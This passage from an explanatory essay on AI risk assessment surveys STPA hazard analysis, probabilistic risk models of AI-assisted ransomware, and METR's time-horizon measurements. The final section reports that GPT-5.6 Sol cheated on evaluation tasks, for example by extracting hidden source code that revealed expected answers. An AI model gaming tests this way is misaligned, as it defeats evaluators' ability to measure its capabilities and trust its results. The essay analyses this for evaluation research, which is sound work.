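The shutdown decision can also fail in other ways. Google's engineers look for scenarios in four places: the controller, its feedback, the path that carries the command, and the controlled process. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) applies this method to a comparable decision, in which an engineer fails to return a faulty service to its previous version. In the first scenario, two teams share the duty and each expects the other to act. In the second, the alert goes to the wrong group. In the third, the engineer lacks permission to make the change and doesn't see the error message. In the fourth,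 the command arrives, but the old version can't restart because it depends on something that has since been switched off. The first three have obvious counterparts in an AI company's shutdown decision, and a rule that gives the blue team more authority would not by itself prevent any of them.

### What Google got for its effort

Google first used STPA in 2020. Mylius reports that in its pilot, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If they worked half-time, the pilot took about five months of one engineer's time, which seems a small effort for a company of Google's size. However, the claim about prevention is a judgement made in hindsight, and John Thomas co-wrote the account of the pilot.

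A later analysis of Google Maps is a better example, because the engineers found the flaw before it caused an incident. Maps receives lists of closed roads from outside organisations. Google's system compared each new list with the previous one and sent Maps only the differences. If a street appeared on the list for the first time, the system sent an instruction to close it. If the closure never reached the map, the next comparison showed no change, because the street was on both lists. The system never resent the instruction, so drivers would have continued to see an open road.

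Klein and colleagues report that every component worked as designed and that the analysis took 26 engineer-hours. They estimate that fixing the flaw after it reached users would have taken months of work. Still, an engineer doing an FMEA could have asked what happens if Maps never receives the message, and might have found the same flaw. The example shows that STPA can find this kind of problem with little engineering time, but not that other methods would miss it.

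Google's engineers also report finding hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, through analyses that each took weeks of engineering time. They fixed some with quick patches and others through planned redesign. These fixes matter more for judging progress than the number of scenarios, since anyone can produce a long list.

### Comparisons in aviation

Aviation has gone further in comparing STPA with other methods. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report on a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA experts, with others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies, learned STPA and applied it to real systems. The organisers then compared their findings with those of teams that had used standard methods, and with safety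 events that neither group had known about. The experts using STPA found real flaws that the other teams had missed. Most of them also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, although they already knew what those problems were.

The report also summarises earlier comparisons, including one from 2020 in which separate teams of professionals analysed a cooling system with STPA, FMEA or fault trees. Fault trees work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The teams did not know about the accidents that had happened in operation, and only STPA revealed the design flaws behind them.

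Another comparison, on an unmanned aircraft, shows how such results can mislead. One team used STPA and another used functional hazard analysis, a standard method that starts from what a system is supposed to do. The standard method gave no coverage of five categories of unsafe coordination, which contained about 45 percent of the known scenarios. In the remaining categories it missed 55 percent of those that STPA had found. If the known scenarios were simply the ones on the STPA team's list, the standard method missed about 75 percent overall:

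0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.75

But on that reading STPA scores 100 percent by construction, and any hazard that both teams missed counts against neither.

Predictions made before an accident avoid this problem. Analysts applied STPA to an equivalent control system years before two aircraft types suffered unexpected shutdowns of both engines, and they identified the same unsafe commands and missing requirements. The software and procedure changes made after the second event matched those the analysts had proposed. This is the most persuasive evidence in the report, though nobody counted the STPA predictions that did not come true.

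Thomas and Van Houdt, who wrote the evaluation, are not neutral. Thomas co-developed STPA and reported the cooling-system comparison, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the aviation agency. They acknowledge that the experts' projects were small and that the evaluation did not cover a full aircraft certification.

### Other uses on AI

In 2023, Heidy Khlaaf proposed using STPA to analyse AI behaviour that emerges from interactions between parts of a system. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that the method needs adapting first. People disagree about which outcomes of an AI system are harmful, and the answer often depends on the context, whereas a plane crash is clearly a loss. Mylius avoided this problem by considering only the company's losses. Someone analysing a public chatbot could not do that, and would have to decide whose losses to include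 before drawing any diagram.

The US Air Force has used STPA before a flight test of an AI-flown aircraft. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) reports that the training and the analysis took only one to two weeks.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output, and an on-call engineer. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved. The tool's builders turned the results into 29 principles and enforce each one at a specific point in their code. This goes further than Mylius because the analysis changed a working system, but the builders were analysing their own tool.

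### No probabilities, and a diagram that may be wrong

STPA produces no probabilities. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but a company with hundreds of scenarios also needs to know which are likely. Mylius replies that data on frontier AI is sparse and that expert judgement may be the best available guide. That is a fair reason to leave numbers out, but it doesn't help the company choose between fixing the authority to shut down and fixing the alarm.

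The results also depend heavily on the control structure. If the analyst leaves out a manager who can overrule the blue team, nobody will examine that manager's commands. Mylius based his diagram on a published sketch rather than a real deployment, which he notes would have more controls. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that even Google's engineers struggled to learn how much detail such a diagram needs in a two-day workshop. Most people who attended Google's later three-day workshop did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

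Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. But Thomas and Van Houdt say a project needs an expert to guide it, and that gaining this expertise typically takes years of experience.

Thomas and Young audited the work of a talented team that had spent several years applying STPA to an important government information system, with disappointing results. They scored the work from 0 to 3 on 70 items, using an industry standard for STPA published in March 2025. Two items did not apply. Of the other 68, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1 and one scored 2, for about 6 percent of the available points. The team had used STPA's vocabulary without doing most of the required work.

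The auditors attribute the poor results to a lack of training, planning and expert guidance, not to STPA. They may well be right, and they note that the standard appeared only in 2025, after the project had begun. But if supporters blame every failure on poor execution, no result can count against the method. A buyer also gets the method as people actually carry it out, so if clever engineers often do it badly, that is a drawback of choosing STPA.

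Mylius's study can't show that STPA finds more than a workshop would, because one person analysed one scenario and no other team tackled it with another method. He says the analysis exposed causes missing from the published safety argument for that scenario, but acknowledges that the argument wasn't meant to be exhaustive. STPA identified that commercial pressure could delay a shutdown, but anyone who has worked in a company might have guessed that. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found it, and he recommends a trial on a real system.

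### A comparison that could go against STPA

In his proposed trial, one or two people would apply STPA inside an AI company and compare the results with the company's existing list of hazards. This would show what STPA adds, but it would exaggerate the method's value, because almost any second review will find something new.

A fairer experiment would give several teams the same documents, access to staff and number of hours. The organisers would randomly assign each team to STPA, FMEA, HAZOP or a well-run workshop, with expert guidance for each. Each method would need more than one team, since a single good team could make a poor method look effective. Reviewers who didn't know which team had written which entry would then remove duplicates and reject implausible entries, so that a team could not win by writing the longest list.

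The overlap between lists gives a rough idea of what everybody missed. If one team finds 40 hazards, another independently finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain to be found. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. It tends to underestimate hazards, because the obvious ones appear on every list.

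The best way to score the lists would be against real events. Each team would seal its list before the company deployed the agent, and after a year the organisers would count how many of the incidents and near misses each team had anticipated. STPA would be worth its extra cost if its teams anticipated clearly more of them than the workshop teams did in the same number of hours. If they did no better, a developer could reasonably keep its workshops and spend the money on something else.

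## Estimating risk in numbers: from nuclear reactors to AI-assisted cybercrime

A company that finishes an STPA may have hundreds of scenarios and no way of telling which are likely. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers addressed this problem with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often accidents will happen by multiplying probabilities along chains of events. Researchers have recently begun to do the same for AI. Experience with nuclear reactors suggests that PRA is worth doing, but that its overall risk estimates should be treated with suspicion.

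### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how often a nuclear reactor would have a serious accident, but such accidents were too rare to count. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team that estimated the rate by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough for engineers to know their rates. The team's Reactor Safety Study, also known by its report number, WASH-1400, appeared in final form in 1975.

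The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches on whether each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from a failure and supplies the probabilities for the event tree's branches.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A reactor loses its outside electricity once in ten years. Two diesel generators should then start, and if neither does, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the core. A generator fails if its fuel has gone bad *or* its starter sticks. Each has a probability of 1 percent, so the probability that a generator fails is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.02. The plant has no working generator only if the first *and* the second fail, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The steam pump fails 5 percent of the time.

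| What happens after the supply fails | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.1 × 0.9996 | 0.09996 |
| Both generators fail, the steam pump works | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.95 | 0.000038 |
| Both generators fail, the steam pump fails | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.05 | 0.000002 |

The last line is a meltdown once in 500,000 years. Suppose that both generators draw on the same fuel tank. Bad fuel could then stop both at once, which raises the chance of losing both to about 1 percent and the frequency of a meltdown to once in 20,000 years. Engineers call a shared source of failure like this a common cause. Now suppose that once in a thousand years a flood disables the generators and the pump together. The tree left out this flood, which is 20 times as frequent as the corrected estimate for a meltdown and 500 times as frequent as the original one.

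### What the nuclear record showed

Rasmussen's team estimated about one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. It also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which designers and regulators had focused on.

In 1978 a group under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group judged the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The reviewers could not determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

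The accident at Three Mile Island followed two months later. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. Believing that the reactor held too much water, they cut back emergency pumps that were working properly. Rasmussen's team had flagged this kind of small leak and human error, so the accident helped the method's reputation. It also exposed a weakness in the method, because one mistaken belief disabled several safeguards at once, and a person who turns off a working pump is harder to represent in a tree than a pump that fails to start.

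At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded generators and switchgear. The operator had designed the plant for a wave of about six metres. Three reactors melted down. Even a careful estimate of how often a diesel generator fails to start would not have revealed this danger, because an external event, the flood, disabled the generators together.

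By then the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and five had melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, about seven times Rasmussen's rate. The comparison is loose, since his team had studied two American plants and the world's reactors include many other designs. Still, Lewis's group had warned of an error of that size.

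### Pricing a ransomware gang

SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the companies' safety frameworks, has built the most detailed models of this kind for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cybercrime. They object that the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only the source of a risk, and that nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk because nobody measures the risk itself.

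The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible attacks, then cut these to nine, favouring attacks that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. The nine range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

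The most complete worked example concerns gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the loss without AI. They started from about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, 80 of those attack companies of the right size, 32 both steal and encrypt data, and ten (plausible range 1 to 40) get in by exploiting a software flaw.

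They estimated the number of attempts per gang per year in three ways. A gang's working hours implied 150, records of past victims implied 350, and the income needed to keep a gang together implied 400. They settled on 200, giving more weight to working hours.

An attempt succeeds only if the gang completes every step below. Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding, so the steps don't have to be independent.

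| Step | Most likely | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw in public-facing software | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

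The most likely values multiply to 6.4 percent. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million, of which roughly $165,000 is ransom (30 percent of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000) and the rest is the cost of recovery. The expected loss is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues then checked whether the result was plausible. The model implies that these ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the business earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million. The research firm Chainalysis put the 2024 total at $813 million. The two totals could have differed widely, so their rough agreement is some evidence for the model, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modelled loss.

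They also tested whether a reviewer would notice false estimates. The team gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind those three. He objected to all three. One expert is a small sample, but most expert reviews include no such test.

### Adding AI

Nobody has data on how much a given AI system improves a gang's chances at each step. Trials like Active Site's could supply such data for biology, but Murray and colleagues point out that some trials, such as one on elite state hackers, are infeasible. The researchers use benchmark scores instead. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the researchers rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards.

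The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Every question had the same form: if this task is the hardest that an AI can solve, and the gang has full use of that AI, what is the probability that the gang completes this step? Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. With ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each, one scenario required 50 judgements from each expert in each round.

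That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios. For those, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. To combine the estimates, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, produced a spread of possible losses.

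For the ransomware gangs, the simulated experts' estimates gave these annual losses:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most common value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every benchmark task used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. Much of the second range overlaps with the first, so even a large improvement in AI changes the estimate by less than the experts' uncertainty about it.

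The earlier $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million here is the peak of a lopsided distribution, so the small difference between them doesn't show that AI adds almost nothing. Multiplying best guesses can give a result several times too high or too low, even when the arithmetic is correct. With 2025 AI, the most likely values for the nine steps multiply to about 11 percent, but the most common overall success rate in the simulation was 1.6 percent.

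The human experts thought the danger was much greater than the simulated experts did. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounds these differences, so some human estimates of the increase in total loss were more than ten times as high. Not all the human experts were careful. One estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

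2025 AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It lowered the expected loss for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than those used for the baseline, and narrowing a range with a long upper tail lowers its average. Some of the apparent protection therefore comes from the narrower ranges rather than from any effect of AI on espionage.

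The link from benchmarks to crime is the weakest part. The researchers used Cybench's scores to judge how AI would affect ransom negotiations, because performance on its cryptography puzzles gives some indication of how well a gang can encrypt files. They concede that neither benchmark suits that step. They also assume in their models that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders don't respond. The October 2025 figures no longer reflect current AI, given what Anthropic's Mythos has since done with software vulnerabilities.

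Murray and colleagues are right to advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, given the 200-fold range. But this means the work has not yet changed a decision or a design, so it falls short on the fourth question in the test for progress. It does much better on the third, because the full reasoning for the ransomware baseline is public. Anyone who thinks there are 30 such gangs rather than ten can change the number and recalculate.

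### Broad bands in place of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, covers a wider range of hazards in less numerical detail. Assessors start from aspects of an AI system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do, and sample the possible hazards. They trace causes backwards and consequences forwards from each hazard, and record their reasoning in a workbook. This combines hazard analysis and estimation in one procedure, whereas SaferAI's researchers chose their scenarios from mostly familiar attacks. The drawback, according to Murray and colleagues, is a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios.

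For likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If those were 50, 10 and 1 percent, for example, the answer would be 1 in 2,000. The assessor places the answer in a band that spans at least a factor of ten, then combines it with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a ten-level matrix. Broad bands suit the evidence better than a figure like $102 million. They are less useful for choosing between safeguards, because a safeguard that halves a risk will often leave it in the same band.

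### Which input drives the result

A simpler case, with invented numbers, shows how to find the input that matters. Fifty criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, 10 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage:

50 × 4 × 0.10 × $2 million = $40 million a year

An AI system then lets each group make 8 attempts and raises the success rate to 15 percent:

50 × 8 × 0.15 × $2 million = $120 million a year

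The extra attempts alone would have raised the loss to $80 million, and the better success rate alone to $60 million. Those two increases add up to $60 million, but the actual increase is $80 million, because the extra attempts also benefit from the higher success rate. To divide the credit, Murray and colleagues take the logarithm of each factor's increase. Attempts doubled and the success rate rose by half, so the share due to attempts is

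ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63

The additional attempts account for 63 percent of the threefold rise and the higher success rate for 37 percent, so a developer in this example would look first at measures that slow attackers down, such as identity checks or limits on use. In SaferAI's nine models, however, attempts per attacker were never the largest driver, and none of the four factors dominated in every model.

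Most of the uncertainty in a risk estimate can come from an input that AI does not change. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 5 to 200, the loss with AI could range from $12 million to $480 million, even though AI did not change the number of groups. Money spent on counting the groups would then improve the estimate more than money spent on another benchmark.

### From a number to a decision

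A loss of $120 million a year is neither acceptable nor unacceptable until someone sets a standard. Feakins and colleagues include setting an acceptable level of risk among the steps that underpin a safety case. Britain has one of the clearest systems for doing it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the country's Health and Safety Executive describes three regions:

- A risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances.
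- A risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable.
- Between these, whoever creates the risk must make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

In a 1949 case about a coal mine, a court explained what "reasonably practicable" means. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This favours safety, because a precaution that costs somewhat more than it saves is still compulsory. The law sets no fixed ratio of cost to risk for "grossly disproportionate".

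ALARP concerns danger to people rather than financial losses, but the invented gangs can illustrate the reasoning. Identity checks that brought attempts back to 4 would save $60 million a year. If they cost $90 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject them. Under ALARP the developer would probably have to introduce them, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. A filter that brought the success rate back to 10 percent would save $40 million on its own, but only $20 million once the identity checks were in place. The case for each safeguard therefore depends on which others the developer already has.

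This reasoning works only if the possible loss is limited. Suppose that a safeguard lowers the annual probability of an accident by one in a million, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. The safeguard is worth £200 a year if the accident would kill 100 people, but £16 billion a year if it would kill all eight billion people alive, even without counting future generations or applying the tilt towards safety. Almost no precaution has a cost grossly disproportionate to that benefit, so ALARP gives the developer no point at which to stop adding precautions.

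The answer also depends on the number analysts know least well. If the safeguard really lowers the probability by one in a hundred million, it is worth £160 million. No test or expert could tell those two probabilities apart, yet the difference between them is worth nearly £16 billion a year.

The upper limit works better because a regulator can declare an annual probability of catastrophe above some figure intolerable, whatever the benefits, without putting a price on the catastrophe. A developer would still have to show that its risk was below the limit. SaferAI's method doesn't help much with this, because the experts estimate the average damage of an attack and not its extremes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous losses may account for much of the expected harm. They suggest modelling these losses separately, and add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability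 that harm exceeds a given amount.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, criticizes estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can derive a probability from the record of similar events, from a well-tested theory, or from personal judgement. Insurers use records of car crashes, and astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids using craters and the laws of motion. Extinction through AI has no comparable record or theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result "pseudo-quantification" in the essay's subtitle.

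There is also no way to find out whose judgement is good. If one forecaster puts the chance of an unprecedented event next year at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.01 percent, the event will almost certainly not happen, and that won't show whose estimate was better. A good record on elections or wars is weak evidence of skill at estimating probabilities that small.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal writes that extrapolating from past deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe today's technology rather than the future systems that people worry about.

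This objection is convincing against a single figure for extinction, and against any policy that would be sound at 5 percent but not at 0.5 percent. It doesn't show that the risk is small, because an official who distrusts the high estimates has the same reason to distrust the low ones. It also applies less to ransomware, where there are thousands of victims a year and a rough count of the money paid. SaferAI's baseline rests partly on such records. The objection applies more strongly to its estimates of what AI adds, which rest on judgement.

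Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that there is little evidence on catastrophic risks and that expert judgement may be the best available, but argues that analysts should do more than ask experts for probabilities. ("P(doom)" is a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Murray and colleagues considered one alternative, a family of methods that can use a range of probabilities instead of a single best value. They chose a simpler approach, partly because these methods can require a lot of computation.

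Defenders of numerical models usually reply that the total is not the main point. Writing down ten gangs and 200 attempts lets critics see exactly which numbers they dispute, which a phrase like "significantly increased risk" does not. The model can also rank safeguards even when its total is wrong.

The example of the invented gangs shows when that second claim holds. With AI, the identity checks remove half of the loss and the filter removes a third, whether there are 5 groups or 500, because the number of groups affects both safeguards equally. But if AI had raised the success rate to 25 percent instead of 15, the filter would remove 60 percent of the loss and become the better choice. The ranking therefore holds despite errors in factors that neither safeguard changes, but large errors in the factors they do change can reverse it.

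That is a problem for SaferAI's models in particular. The human and simulated experts agreed on probabilities but not on quantities, so a comparison between two safeguards that each block a step of the attack is fairly trustworthy. Comparing one of these safeguards with a measure that deters people from attacking at all is much less trustworthy. The rankings also leave out safeguards against attacks that nobody modelled, and the sea wall at Fukushima had the same problem.

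A numerical model can at least be tested against recorded losses. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when recorded losses did not change, which would be strong evidence against the model. Smaller errors would be harder to detect. The average ransom payment in one large industry survey fell from $2 million to $1 million between 2024 and 2025, and with changes that large, a model that wrongly predicted a 50 percent rise could go uncorrected for years.

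## Measuring what a model can do: time horizons and cyber ranges

SaferAI's cybercrime models used benchmark scores to represent what an AI system can do, so any error in the scores carried through to the estimated losses. A company that uses a capability test to decide which safeguards a model needs should want to know the test's range, its error and how it was calibrated, just as an engineer would with a pressure gauge. METR's time horizon is a good test to examine in this way because METR has published so much about the test's faults.

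### From task times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one of the longest, at eight hours, is to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

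Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Each model tried each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

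p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is the same as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task and *p* is the model's chance of success. Fitting the curve gives *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. β controls how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose, for illustration, a model has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and β is 1. Its chance of success is 80 percent on a one-hour task, 50 percent on a four-hour task and 20 percent on a 16-hour task, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

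The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, so it isn't 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

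The human times also depend on whom METR timed. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. So a four-hour task takes a skilled newcomer four hours, but might take someone who knows the code less than an hour.

A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A statement that a model "has a 12-hour horizon" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of work and whose working time the hours measure.

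### How far off a reading can be

METR calculates its 95 percent intervals by resampling. It randomly draws task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again to get a new horizon. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the interval. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

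The choice of tasks causes most of this spread, but it isn't the only source of error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates the size of several others:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Correct a mistake in the curve fitting (made in March 2026) | Up to 20% lower |
| Use other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
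| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Treat every task over eight hours as eight hours | 10–15% lower |
| Allow for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's time horizon can fall when its record improves. When METR's analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it reached 50 percent at a shorter task length.

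Some corrections raise the figures. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, although their failures suggest that the task takes longer than the successful times imply. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting these failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. It also found that their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent whatever the assumptions. An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same percentage doesn't affect the growth rate.

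Time horizons are therefore better evidence about the pace of progress than about any one model. This makes them less useful for safety frameworks, whose thresholds apply to individual models.

Even the growth rate needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

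### The top of the range

A suite can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it contains tasks that the model usually fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger suite reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

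But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 long tasks, and estimated how long the rest would take. Its checks suggest that 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, and none longer than 30 hours. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that the new suite was already nearly saturated, and in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

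Thin coverage also makes a test easier to distort. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's data contained only 14 tasks, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could have unintentionally lengthened its model's measured horizon by training it on similar topics.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

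In June 2026 METR tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

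METR worked out the horizon under three rules for scoring these attempts:

| A cheating attempt counts as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards it | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| A success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if the cheating attempts are discarded, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, so counting cheating as success moves this task from beyond the horizon to within it. Because there are so few long tasks, a few such changes can move the whole curve.

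Each rule also has its own flaw. A model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its capability. Counting it as a success credits the model with engineering it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

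METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The two larger ones are far above 16 hours, the limit up to which it considers the suite reliable. The smallest depends on METR having caught the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

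METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The judgement may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it. In effect, METR assumed that the model was close to the trend, but measurement is most needed when a model might depart from it.

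The episode also blurs the distinction between capability and propensity, because what the model tended to do spoiled METR's measurement of what it could do.

### Longer tasks and messier work

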